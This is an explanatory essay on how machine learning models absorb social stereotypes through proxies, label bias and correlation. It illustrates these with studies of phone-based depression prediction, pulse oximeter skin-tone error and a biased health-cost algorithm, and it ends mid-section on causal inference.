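# How machine learning models pick up social stereotypes from sensor, behavioural and text data

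## The data, the models and the meaning of stereotype

Machine learning builds computer programs from examples instead of hand-written rules. To make a program that tells doctors from nurses in photographs, engineers collect many past cases, and a training procedure searches them for statistical patterns that predict the right answer. The resulting program is called a model. Models built this way also pick up associations between social groups and traits. *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) reports that language software has linked women with homemaking and men with programming, and that image software has linked women with shopping and men with driving. Such links can enter a model through its data without anyone writing them in, and the data seldom contain whatever would explain them.

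The data fall roughly into three kinds. Sensor data are a device's measurements, such as images, sound, location, movement or the light reflected from a wrist to a fitness watch. Behavioural logs record what people do, such as unlocking a phone, clicking a link or buying something. Text is behaviour too, since somebody chose to write it, but it differs from the other two in an important way, because a sentence, unlike a trace of wrist movements, can state outright that nurses are kind or that engineers are men.

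In *(Un)fair devices*, a review of research on phones and wearables, Yfantidou, Constantinides and colleagues (2023) point out that a sensor signal records an effect but not its cause. Alcohol and stress can both raise the heart rate, for example, and the signal looks the same. Group differences are also harder to spot in sensor data. Hardly anyone could tell skin tone from a column of blood-oxygen values, though it is easy to see in a photograph.

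### From a phone to a prediction

Adler, Stamatis and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring algorithmic bias to analyze the reliability of AI tools*, trained models to estimate the risk of depression from Android phone data. The data came from 650 participants in a US study that ran from 2019 to 2021. For 16 weeks, an app on each phone logged its GPS position every five minutes and the time of every screen unlock.

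Two weeks of recording produced about 4,000 positions per person, plus the phone unlocks. The researchers reduced these data to a few dozen summary numbers, such as how long the person stayed at home, how many different places they visited, how regular their movements were from day to day, and how often they unlocked the phone between six in the morning and noon. Each number is a feature, meaning a quantity the model receives as input. Some features are themselves estimates. For example, the researchers did not measure sleep directly, so they used an algorithm to estimate it from the gaps between unlocks.

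Every three weeks, the app also gave participants the PHQ-8, a questionnaire about depressive symptoms over the past two weeks. Participants scored each symptom from 0 to 3, and a total of 10 or more counted as clinically significant depression. The model is meant to predict this recorded yes-or-no outcome, called the label.

Each training example therefore describes one person's fortnight as a list of features with a label. Supervised training uses many such examples to set the model's internal values so that its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The best model in this study was a random forest, which combines the answers of many decision trees (100 in this case). Each tree is a chain of up to ten yes-or-no questions about the features, such as "more than 20 unlocks before noon?". For a new person, the forest produces a risk score between 0 and 1. To check the scores, the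 researchers trained the model on 520 participants and tested it on the remaining 130, then repeated this with different splits.

Given two weeks of data from someone with significant symptoms and two weeks from someone without, the model ranked the two correctly only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Adler and colleagues expected a poor result because similar tools had also done poorly in large and varied populations.

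Some information was lost between the phone and the score. A trip to see friends and a trip to sort out a benefits claim can add the same amount to a mobility feature. The label splits a scale at a cutoff, so totals of 9 and 10 fall into different classes. The models never received anyone's age, sex, race or income, but the features still carried some of that information. Younger participants used their phones more in the daytime than older ones, so a count of unlocks gives a little information about age. A feature that carries information about something unrecorded is a proxy (the textbook case is a postcode that reveals income). Proxies matter most when they carry information about a protected attribute, a characteristic such as sex, race or age on which many decisions may not lawfully or fairly depend.

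The forest could use only correlation, the tendency of two things to vary together. Traffic tends to be slow on days when many people carry umbrellas, so an umbrella count would predict journey times reasonably well. But handing out umbrellas on a dry morning wouldn't slow traffic. Rain is a confounder, a common cause of both the umbrellas and the slow traffic. A table of umbrella counts and journey times doesn't show this, and telling causes from correlations takes further assumptions or experiments. This may not matter for pure prediction as long as rain continues to affect both. Problems arise when someone acts on the prediction as though umbrellas slowed traffic, or uses the model in a city where people carry umbrellas against the sun.

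### Training by filling in the gaps

Labels take effort to collect because somebody has to answer a questionnaire or give a blood sample, whereas watches and websites produce unlabelled records around the clock. Much of current machine learning therefore starts by hiding part of the data and training the model to predict it from the rest. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn by predicting the next piece of a text. Models for wearable data usually learn by reconstructing hidden stretches of the signal, an approach that *Learning Longitudinal Health Representations from EHR and Wearable Data* (2026) traces back to language models that fill in hidden words.

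*Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes SensorFM, a Google model trained on about two billion hours of data from five million users of Fitbit and Pixel watches. The model takes in one day at a time as a grid of 34 measurements, including heart rate, steps and skin temperature, with a value for every minute. Training cuts the grid into 20-minute pieces and hides a large share of them. The hidden pieces may be scattered, or they may cover a block of time, as if the wearer had taken the watch off, or whole measurements, as if a sensor had failed. The model fills in the gaps, and the training procedure scores it by the average squared difference between its guesses and the values the watch recorded.

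To do this well, the model has to compress each day into a list of numbers, called a representation, that captures what matters for guessing the rest. Using these representations, the team needed only a simple linear model and a modest set of labelled people (13,985 in all) for each of 35 prediction tasks, from diabetes to anxiety.

The researchers did not give SensorFM the wearers' age or gender during this first stage. Yet when they plotted its representations on a two-dimensional map, the points showed clear patterns by age, gender and body-mass index. Supplying demographic facts separately also helped the largest version less than it helped smaller versions on 33 of the 35 tasks, which the researchers take as a hint that the largest version had already learned this information. Such a map is suggestive rather than precise, and the pattern is not troubling in itself, since hearts and sleep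 do change with age. But it does show that a model can pick up group membership even when its inputs leave it out.

### Three things that go by the name of bias

People who argue about biased models often mean different things by "bias". In its oldest technical sense, bias is prior information or assumption. Every learner needs it, because countless rules fit any finite set of examples and a program must have some basis for choosing among them, such as the assumption that similar inputs lead to similar outputs. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, extend this sense to any regularity a program extracts from data, including the harmless one that flowers are more pleasant than insects. They reserve "prejudice" for harmful biases, and argue that only the consequences distinguish prejudice from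 other biases. If they are right, no purely mathematical filter could remove the harmful biases and leave the rest, because the harm depends on the society in which the model is used.

The word "stereotype" is also used for unequal error rates, where a model is wrong more often, or in a different direction, for one group than for another. In the depression study, the model's ranking score was 55% overall, but 46% among people with family incomes under $20,000 and 45% among the uninsured. Researchers who study personal devices rarely look for such gaps. In the journal that Yfantidou and colleagues surveyed, at most a tenth of the papers reported any fairness assessment.

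Bias can also mean a learned link between a group and a trait, as when software labels female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. A model can have this bias without any gap in error rates between groups. If the software made those two mistakes equally often on pictures of equal numbers of women and men, it would be equally accurate for both sexes but still be sorting people by stereotype. The different uses of "bias" all refer to a systematic tendency in a model's associations or outputs. Calling that tendency harmful also requires naming the harm.

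The pulse oximeter is a good example of unequal error that doesn't come from a stereotype. It clips onto a fingertip, shines red and infrared light through it, and estimates how much oxygen the blood is carrying from how much of each the tissue absorbs. Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, tested five oximeter models that England's health service had supplied to Covid patients at home. They compared more than 11,000 readings from 903 intensive-care patients with laboratory measurements of arterial blood. They also measured skin tone directly with an optical instrument, whereas many earlier studies had used race or ethnicity as a proxy.

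Pulse oximeter readings were on average 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for patients with dark skin than for those with light skin. This small difference matters because the home scheme told patients to seek help at a reading of 94% or below. When the true value was 92% or lower, the reading was still above 94% in 1.2% to 26.9% of measurements for lighter skin, depending on the device, and in 7.6% to 62.2% for darker skin. False alarms were rarer for darker skin. The patients were on ventilators, so the exact rates may not carry over to people at home, though the direction agrees with earlier work. *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry* likewise found that small differences in average error and in scatter added up to about twice the risk of missed low oxygen for Black patients.

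Pulse oximeters misread dark skin for a physical reason. *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* showed in experiments on live pigs that pigment weakens the response of the red-light signal to changes in oxygen. The device contains no association between race and health, and it would misread dark skin even in a society with no racial stereotypes. The harm is still real, and regulators have moved slowly. The US regulator, the FDA, issued draft guidance on testing the devices in January 2025. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported in October 2026 that finalising it was among the agency's second-tier priorities.

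However, measurement error can become a learned link when a model is trained on the measurements. Suppose a hospital used oximeter readings as a model's labels. The labels would slightly overstate the oxygen levels of dark-skinned patients, and a model that fitted them closely would reproduce the error as a fact about the group.

### What makes an association a stereotype

A stereotype is an association between a social group and a trait that a person or program applies to individual members of the group. Psychologists usually treat stereotypes as beliefs and distinguish them from prejudice, which is an attitude, and discrimination, which is behaviour. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues use "prejudice" more broadly. A model has no beliefs in the ordinary sense, so when researchers speak of stereotypes in a model, they mean that its representations or outputs contain the association.

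In *A Comprehensive Framework to Operationalize Social Stereotypes for Responsible AI Evaluations*, Davani, Pérez-Urbina and colleagues (2025) describe a stereotype by its group and trait, and also by the character of the association, the people who hold it, and the time and place in which it has its meaning. People in different regions know different stereotypes about the same group, so a list that annotators compile in North America will miss many that circulate in India.

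Their framework also covers stereotypes that have a statistical basis. Some of the links between gender and occupation in language software match US census figures on who does which job, and many Hindus do pray in temples. The association between Hindus and temples becomes a stereotype when somebody treats it as true of Hindus in general or of a particular Hindu. A model that has learned a correct average can therefore still apply a stereotype when it uses that average to judge a person.

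The opposite mistake is to count every group difference in a model as a stereotype. Wang and colleagues asked 80 people in the United States which of 80 everyday objects they stereotypically associated with men or with women. For only 13 objects, including handbags for women and trucks for men, did more than half of the people asked report a stereotype. Nobody reported one for 18 objects, including the keyboard, which earlier research had offered as an example of a male stereotype in image software. Often only about twenty people judged a given object, so the exact counts deserve little weight, but they still show that researchers' intuitions are an unreliable guide to which stereotypes the public recognises.

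### Measuring associations in people

Asking people about their associations has limits because they may not know them or may not want to reveal them. The psychologist Anthony Greenwald and colleagues introduced the Implicit Association Test (IAT) in 1998 to get around this. *Implicit association tests for all* explains that the test compares how quickly people sort things under different pairings.

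The Implicit Association Test uses differences in response speed as a measure of how strongly two concepts go together in a person's mind. Participants sort words that appear one at a time by pressing one of two keys. In one round, the left key is for flowers and pleasant words, and the right key is for insects and unpleasant words. In another round, insects share a key with pleasant words, and flowers with unpleasant words. Most people are faster when flowers are paired with pleasant words. Among the 32 participants in the original flower experiment, the effect size was 1.35, and psychologists conventionally call 0.8 large.

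The race version uses faces of Black and White people and words such as "excellent" and "evil". White participants are typically faster and more accurate when White faces and positive words share a key, according to *The Effects of the 2020 BLM Protests on Racial Bias*. A fast pairing is evidence of an association, but it doesn't show that the person endorses it.

Researchers dispute whether a person's score on the Implicit Association Test (IAT) shows how that person will behave. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Data from Behavior Analysis on Anti-Black Bias* describes the test's power to predict real discrimination as modest, but notes the argument that even small effects may have serious consequences across a society. In *Comparing the ability of the IAT and of the SC-IAT*, Epifania, Anselmi and Robusto (2025) note that studies comparing how well different implicit tests predict behaviour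 often administer or score them inconsistently. Researchers also average IAT scores over many people to draw conclusions about a population. This use is more similar to tests on word vectors, which are lists of numbers that encode how words occur in text, because a large body of text has many authors and no single person whose behaviour researchers could check.

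## Why minimising prediction error reproduces group averages

A model learns associations during training, which usually minimises its average prediction error. That goal alone makes group membership useful, even if the engineers never think about groups.

A model with no inputs has to make the same guess for everyone. Suppose three people have outcomes of 40, 50 and 90, and the training procedure scores each guess by its squared distance from the outcome, as Google's team did with SensorFM's guesses about hidden watch data. A guess of 50 gives squared errors of 100, 0 and 1,600, which total 1,700. A guess of 60, the mean, gives 400, 100 and 900, which total 1,400. The mean gives the smallest total of any guess, because the average squared error always equals the variance (the average squared distance of the outcomes from their mean) plus the squared distance between the guess and the mean.

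The same arithmetic applies among people with identical inputs, where the best guess is their mean outcome. Statisticians call this the conditional expectation and write it E[Y | X], the expected label Y given the inputs X. *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework* (2024) notes the classical result that this function minimises squared error when there are no further constraints. For a yes-or-no label, the mean is the proportion of yeses, so the target is a probability. Real models only approximate the conditional expectation, since data are limited and few people share exactly the same inputs.

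Training a model to minimise prediction error treats a protected attribute like any other input. If two groups of equal size have mean outcomes of 60 and 50, a model that can't tell them apart minimises its squared error by predicting 55 for everybody. That prediction is 5 away from each group's mean, which adds 25 to the average squared error. A model that can tell the groups apart can avoid this extra error. The reduction depends on how far the averages differ and not on why they differ, so using a difference that comes from past discrimination or a confounder reduces error as much as using any other difference of the same size.

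### Noisy scores and the pull of the group mean

A model usually has some information about the individual as well as the group. Economists worked out how the two combine in the 1970s, while trying to explain why employers might treat equally qualified workers differently. Edmund Phelps published a short model in 1972, which Aigner and Cain restated and criticised in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets* (1977).

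In the model, an employer wants to know an applicant's skill but sees only a test score, which equals the skill plus a random error that averages zero. Skill and error both follow bell curves and are unrelated to each other. The reliability of the score, r, is the proportion of the variation in scores that comes from skill:

r = variance of skill / (variance of skill + variance of error)

Under these assumptions, the conditional expectation of skill is a straight line in the score. The slope of a least-squares line is the covariance of skill and score divided by the variance of the score. Since the error is unrelated to skill, that covariance is just the variance of skill, and the slope is r. The line also passes through the group mean, because the best guess for someone with an average score is average skill. Therefore:

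prediction = group mean + r × (score − group mean)

prediction = r × score + (1 − r) × group mean

Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls every prediction towards the mean. This makes sense when scores depend partly on luck. Someone who scores 70 in a group that averages 50 might have a skill of 60 and have had a good day, or a skill of 80 and have had a bad one. Skills of 60 are much more common than skills of 80 in that group, so a good day is more likely. In a group that averages 60, a score of 70 is probably due less to luck.

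The table shows the predictions for two people who both score 70, one from each group.

| Reliability of the score (r) | Prediction, group mean 60 | Prediction, group mean 50 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 65 | 60 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 69 | 68 | 1 |
| 1 | 70 | 70 | 0 |

The gap is always (1 − r) times the difference between the group means, so noisier measurement makes group membership matter more. The employer gains nothing from knowing the group if the test is perfect, and has nothing else to go on if the test is useless. When signals are weak, as with the phone data that ranked depressed participants correctly only 55% of the time, group averages can strongly affect the predictions.

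Equally skilled people from different groups can receive different predictions on average. Errors in individual scores cancel out over many applicants, so those whose true skill is 70 score 70 on average. At r = 0.5, their average prediction is 65 in one group and 60 in the other, even though the average prediction for each group as a whole is exactly right. Aigner and Cain call this an apparent paradox and attribute it to the combination of unequal group means and imperfect information.

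Fang and Moro (2010), in *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*, define statistical discrimination as using observable characteristics as a proxy for relevant ones that the decision-maker can't see. It requires no hostility, and it describes a trained model better than it describes many employers, because training explicitly minimises prediction error. Aigner and Cain, who helped develop the theory, doubted that it explained much of the discrimination in real labour markets.

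### Deleting the protected attribute

Deleting group membership from the inputs, a remedy researchers call fairness through unawareness, works poorly when other inputs reveal the group. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) calls this problem redundant encoding, meaning that the data contain the same fact more than once. For instance, months or years of online activity may reveal a person's demographic group even if no single click does.

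US law forbids lenders to use race as an input to consumer lending models. Anyone trying to make these models racially fair therefore has to estimate race, and a popular method uses surname and location, according to *Multiaccurate Proxies for Downstream Fairness* (2021). A model given surname and location can use the same correlation with race.

A model can reproduce group averages without producing an explicit estimate of anyone's race. When the group column is removed, training still pushes the model towards predicting the mean outcome given the remaining inputs. That mean is an average of the group-specific predictions, weighted by the probability that someone with those inputs belongs to each group. *Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access* (2020) derives this for a school that estimates applicants' skill without using their group membership.

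Return to the two people who scored 70 on a test with r = 0.5. The group-specific predictions were 65 and 60. Suppose that postcode, school and the score itself together put a 90% probability on one applicant belonging to the group with the higher mean, and a 10% probability on the other. Suppose too that the postcode and school carry no further information about skill. The predictions are then:

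0.9 × 65 + 0.1 × 60 = 64.5

0.1 × 65 + 0.9 × 60 = 60.5

Deleting the attribute has narrowed the gap from 5 points to 4. It has also changed who gets the lower prediction. Someone from the higher-scoring group who lives in the other group's neighbourhood now gets 60.5 too, and someone from the lower-scoring group with an atypical address gets 64.5. The model only has to learn that certain postcodes go with lower outcomes, which it would learn anyway.

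Deleting all the proxies as well is difficult. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection in a Fairness under Unawareness* (2023) reports experiments in which classifiers could still predict gender or race after the researchers had removed the sensitive features and the features correlated with them. Some of the remaining information lay in non-linear combinations of features, which checking one feature at a time would miss.

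Many proxies also carry information that a decision-maker has good reason to want. In *Wrong side of the tracks*, DeDeo (2016) imagines a scholarship committee that wants to fund the students most likely to graduate and finds that physical fitness improves its predictions. Fitness might reflect persistence, or it might reflect access to a playground and therefore family wealth, which brings better contacts later on. The correlation is the same either way, so a procedure that only minimises error does not distinguish between the two explanations. DeDeo adds that knowing the protected attribute can sometimes improve fairness, for example when a committee wants to allow for the obstacles an applicant has faced.

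### When the label carries the stereotype

The discussion so far has assumed that the label measures the outcome of interest. Often that outcome is hard to observe, so the label records somebody's opinion or a convenient substitute instead. The result is label bias, a systematic difference between the recorded label and the outcome it stands for.

Stereotypes enter a model most directly through labels that record past human judgements. If the label records whether a recruiter considered a candidate qualified, the conditional expectation is the average opinion of recruiters about candidates with those inputs. Suppose the recruiters marked every woman down by 10 points. A model with sex as an input would learn the full markdown, and it would be accurate when tested against further judgements from the same recruiters. Recorded diagnoses present the same problem because they depend partly on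 the clinician's judgement and the resources available, as *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* points out.

Proxies for sex determine how the model distributes the 10-point penalty for women across candidates. If half the candidates are women and the inputs contain no information about sex, the model can only spread the penalty evenly, so everyone loses 5 points. If the inputs make it 90% likely that one candidate is a woman and 10% likely that another is, the first loses 9 points and the second loses 1.

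Experiments support the idea that the combination causes the harm. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, took seven datasets, on subjects such as income, credit risk and chest X-rays, and altered the training data in controlled ways. They removed some or all of the examples from a disadvantaged group, switched some of its favourable labels to unfavourable ones, and made the proxies stronger or weaker. They measured proxy strength by how well a separate model could predict the protected attribute from the other features. They left the test data unchanged so that they could check the results against the original labels.

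Leaving a group out of the training data did less harm than the research literature had suggested, while label bias combined with strong proxies for group membership could do far more. The label bias was simulated by switching labels at random within a group, which is a crude imitation of real prejudice, and the original labels in such datasets may have biases of their own. Still, the result is evidence against the common assumption that collecting more data from a neglected group will fix the problem. If the new labels have the same bias, they will only help the model learn it.

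### Health costs as a stand-in for illness

The best-known case of label bias is a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. By industry estimates, health systems applied such tools to about 200 million people a year.

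The extra care came from a programme for people with complex needs, which offered dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The algorithm calculated the scores from the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but did not use race. Its label was each patient's total medical cost in the following year.

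Unlike most outside auditors, the researchers could see the algorithm's inputs, its label and the patients' later health. At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score, which is important because a count of recorded conditions can depend on who gets diagnosed. To estimate the effect of this gap, the researchers simulated swapping healthier White patients above the cutoff for sicker Black patients below it until the gap closed. This raised the Black share of the automatically identified group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

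However, a given score from the algorithm predicted about the same cost for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an accurate forecast of spending had to underestimate Black patients' needs. All the patients had insurance, so to explain the gap Obermeyer and colleagues looked to other barriers to care, such as transport and work, and to mistrust and doctors' perceptions of Black patients.

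The researchers then trained three new models in the same way, again without race, and changed only the label.

| Label | Black patients in the highest-risk 3% | Share of all costs in that 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% |

Choosing a different label nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients in the highest-risk group, while predicting cost modestly less accurately. Doctors' decisions made much less difference. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked people at random within each band of risk.

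The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same pattern. At equal risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. A new label that combined health with cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. Changing the label worked in this case because the hospital already had better measurements of illness. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, published in 2025, studied the same problem and found that a sample of 1,024 patients was enough for its method to identify the least biased of the three labels.

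A better label is not always available. Courts want to know who will commit another crime, but the records show only who gets arrested. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that giving a model trained on arrests additional accurate information can make its predictions of crime worse. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but only one lives in a heavily policed area. If the area has little effect on how people behave, the one in the heavily policed area has probably committed fewer offenses, because each offense there is more likely to lead to an arrest. For the same reason, that person is more likely to be arrested again. A model that uses the address will predict arrest more accurately but will wrongly raise its estimate of that person's risk of crime.

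Their general rule is to leave out a feature if, given the other features, it correlates with the label in one direction and with the true outcome in the other. Nobody can compute the second correlation when the true outcome isn't recorded, so the choice rests on assumptions about how the records were produced. If the label differs from the truth only by independent random noise, the problem disappears and more information generally helps.

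### The defence from accuracy

If the label is sound and the group averages are correct, a bank or hospital that uses the averages will make less error overall than one that ignores them. Aigner and Cain defend employers' use of group averages. In their basic model, employers pay workers their expected productivity, and each group's average pay matches its average productivity. They argue that equal pay for equal scores would discriminate against the group with the higher average. They would place the injustice earlier, in schooling and training, though they grant that paying people their expected productivity isn't necessarily good social policy.

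Many people feel that this still fails to treat applicants as individuals. At r = 0.5, half the weight in someone's prediction comes from the average of other people. Aigner and Cain respond by asking what would count as a person's own characteristic. A test score also groups someone with everyone else who got that score. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2017) notes that the objection is surprisingly hard to state coherently, partly because it seems to rule out generalising from any group, not only from race or sex. It would then be wrong for an insurer to use driving experience. A narrower objection still holds, which is that a further penalty is worse for some groups because of their history, and that low average error doesn't settle who should bear the remaining errors.

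Unequal measurement is a more technical problem for the defence. Suppose two groups both have a mean skill of 55, but the test has a reliability of 0.9 for the first and 0.5 for the second. Applicants who score 70 get predictions of 68.5 in the first group and 62.5 in the second. Applicants who score 40 get 41.5 and 47.5. The noisier test lowers predictions for high scorers and raises them for low scorers, so the average prediction is the same for both groups. But employers and universities mostly select from the top. To reach a prediction of 65, an applicant needs a score of about 66 in the first group and 75 in the second. In a model that Fang and Moro describe, the probability that the better-measured group takes every job approaches one as the number of candidates per job grows.

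The prediction is optimal only given the information someone chose to collect. In the lending model of *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* (2021), more precise information about the group with the lower mean increased the share of its creditworthy members who got loans and left the other group's share roughly unchanged. Precise enough information could remove the disparity.

Decisions based on group averages can also help produce those averages. In a model that Kenneth Arrow proposed in 1973 and Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury developed in 1993, two groups start out identical, and workers decide whether to pay for training that employers can't observe directly. Fang and Moro set out the steps. Suppose a good test result is three times as likely from a trained worker as from an untrained one. If employers believe that 60% of one group has trained, a good result means an 82% chance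 that a worker from that group is trained. If they believe that 20% of the other group has trained, the same result means a 43% chance. An employer who requires at least a 50% chance will therefore give skilled work only to the worker from the first group. Members of the second group then have little reason to pay for training, so few do, and the employers' belief turns out to be correct. A model trained on the resulting records would accurately reflect the difference between the groups, and using it would help to maintain that difference.

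Even a mistaken belief can last if employers never find out that it is wrong. Aigner and Cain's assumption that competition would weed out employers who misjudged a group depends on that discovery. In the simulated labour market of *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (2020), firms hire one worker each in turn and learn from the record of earlier hires. A small group generates few records, so the early estimate of its skill may by chance be much too low. Firms then stop hiring from the group and never get the evidence that would correct the estimate.

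## Why correlations alone do not reveal causes

A model can learn a real difference between two groups without learning why they differ. Causes that call for quite different remedies can produce exactly the same records, and training on those records does not help a model distinguish between them.

### Three sources of the same correlation

Suppose a phone study finds depressive symptoms in 60% of people who use their phones late at night and in 40% of everyone else. *Knowledge is Power* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a paper on predicting court judgments, lists three ways a correlation can arise: causation, confounding and selection into the data. Causal diagrams distinguish these with arrows from causes to effects.

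| Source | Diagram | If everyone stopped using phones at night |
|---|---|---|
| Causation | night use → symptoms | Fewer people would have symptoms |
| Confounder | night use ← shift work → symptoms | No change |
| Selection | night use → joining the study ← symptoms | No change |

Device use at night may be correlated with depression because it reduces sleep and the lost sleep brings on symptoms. Depression could also cause the night-time use, since people with depression often lie awake.

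Shift work would be a confounder if it led to both night-time phone use and symptoms. Suppose 80% of shift workers and 30% of non-shift workers have symptoms, regardless of how they use their phones. If 60% of night-time phone users work shifts, their rate of symptoms is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 60%. If only 20% of people who don't use their phones at night work shifts, their rate is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 40%.

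Selection is harder to spot because the population may contain no link. Imagine 600 night users and 600 other people, with symptoms in 240 of each group. Everyone joins the study except 200 of the 360 healthy night users, who are out with friends. The study then has 400 night users, of whom 240, or 60%, have symptoms, compared with 40% of the others.

Making everyone put their phones away is an intervention, as was handing out umbrellas on a dry morning. To intervene is to set a variable from outside instead of observing the value it takes. Researchers write P(symptoms | night use) for the rate of symptoms among people who happen to use their phones at night, and P(symptoms | do(night use)) for the rate if somebody made everyone do so. In a diagram, an intervention deletes every arrow into the variable it sets. In the shift-work example, the first rate is 60%. If half of all people are night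 users, the second is 50%, the same as the overall rate, because shift work no longer determines who is on the phone.

### When different diagrams fit equally well

Statisticians call two causal diagrams observationally equivalent if both can give every combination of recorded values the same frequency. More records of the same kind don't help to choose between them, because they only improve the estimates of frequencies on which the diagrams already agree. With only two recorded variables, an arrow in either direction can reproduce any correlation between them, and so can an unrecorded common cause.

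Recording a third variable sometimes helps. If night use and symptoms are linked only through shift work, they are unrelated among shift workers and also among everyone else. That pattern would rule out a direct arrow between them, but it would fit a chain (night use → shift work → symptoms) as well as a common cause. When arrows from two variables meet at a third, the pattern is different. The two causes can be unrelated in the population but related among cases that share the effect, as happened among the people who joined the phone study. When the data include every common cause and selection plays no part, two diagrams are equivalent if they link the same pairs of variables and agree on every place where arrows from two unlinked variables meet.

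Assumptions, for instance about the form of the random noise, can sometimes settle which of two variables causes the other. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) cites the causal hierarchy theorem, which shows that without such assumptions, observational data are almost never enough to answer every question about interventions.

### Two worlds with identical records

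A hypothetical dataset covers 300 people from each of two groups and records only their group and whether they succeed in a job. In group A, 180 people succeed (60%), and in group B, 120 do (40%).

In world one, the gap comes from a difference in training that nobody recorded (group → training → success). In both groups, two-thirds of people with training succeed, compared with one-third of people without it. In group A, 240 people have had the training and 60 have not, so 160 + 20 = 180 succeed. In group B, 60 have had it and 240 have not, so 40 + 80 = 120 succeed.

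In the second world, training makes no difference and group membership directly affects success (group → success), perhaps because customers avoid members of B. The totals are again 180 and 120, so only an intervention can distinguish the two worlds.

| Success rate | World one, A | World one, B | World two, A | World two, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| If everyone had training | 67% | 67% | 60% | 40% |

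A model that minimises prediction error will give members of A a 60% chance of success and members of B a 40% chance in both worlds, with the same average error. In world one, this ranks many people in the wrong order. The model places the 60 untrained members of A, who each have a 33% chance of success, above the 60 trained members of B, who each have a 67% chance.

It would also be a mistake to treat the gap as a trait of group B, for example by describing its members as less capable. Observations support one explanation over another only if they are more probable under it. Any set of records is equally probable in both worlds, so someone who starts out thinking the two worlds equally likely should still think so after a million records. A third explanation, that members of B have less natural ability, fits the records equally well, so the data don't favour it either. Even world two doesn't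 support it, because customers' prejudice is a fact about the customers, not about B's ability.

Recording who was trained would distinguish these two worlds, because trained members of A and B would succeed equally often in world one but not in world two. It still wouldn't show whether training causes success. If motivated people seek out training and would have succeeded anyway, the records would look the same as in world one, even though training everyone would achieve nothing.

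One way to test a causal story is to check its other consequences. DeDeo gives the example of a scholarship committee that considers applicants' fitness. If fitness matters because it shows persistence, excellence at handball should count as much as excellence at squash. A procedure that prefers a squash player from Manhattan to a handball player from the Bronx is probably selecting for something other than persistence.

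Court judgments make the problem unusually clear because the law specifies which facts should matter. Chen and colleagues list 25 sets of relationships that a model could learn from case descriptions and outcomes. Eleven of them can reduce the training error to zero, but only one follows the law. In their example, the robbery records contain more cases in which men did serious damage, so a model can learn to link men with heavier sentences even though the damage is what matters. Ordinary testing won't expose the mistake if the test cases come from the same source and contain the same imbalance.

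### What "spurious" means

Researchers often call a misleading correlation "spurious" but disagree about what the word means. In statistics it usually means that a correlation isn't causal and arises by chance or from a third variable. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers and found that only 12 (4%) used a causal definition. Far more used the word for correlations that fail on new data (126 papers), are irrelevant to the task (104), do harm (80) or wouldn't be used by a human (53). Some papers used it in more than one of these senses.

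These definitions conflict because a correlation can be non-causal and still useful. The phase of the moon affects both the tides and the brightness of the night. As Bell and Wang point out, a model could predict tides fairly well from moonlight, although shining floodlights on the beach wouldn't affect them. An accurate and stable correlation can still do harm. Abusive posts often mention minority groups, but a filter that relies on this will also flag harmless posts containing the word "gay".

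Any correlation breaks down under some change of conditions, so whether it fails on new data depends on which new data the researcher has in mind. In *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning*, Liu, Chaudhary and Wang (2023) put "causal" and "spurious" in quotation marks because the features a model should use depend on its purpose. They note that when the purpose is fairness, those features need not be causal.

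World one shows why the strict statistical definition is not enough for judging stereotypes. If employers excluded members of B from training because of their group, membership lowered their chances of success through the missed training. The correlation between group and success is then causal, but it doesn't reflect a trait of the group. It seems clearest to call a correlation spurious when it doesn't reflect the causal relation of interest and may not hold in other settings, and to treat harm as a separate question.

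### Where a model could get causal information

A model's data can include more than passive observations. *The Algorithmic Unconscious*, an essay from 2026, therefore goes too far when it claims that language models observe only which words occur together, and so may repeat causal relations from their training text but cannot infer causal structure.

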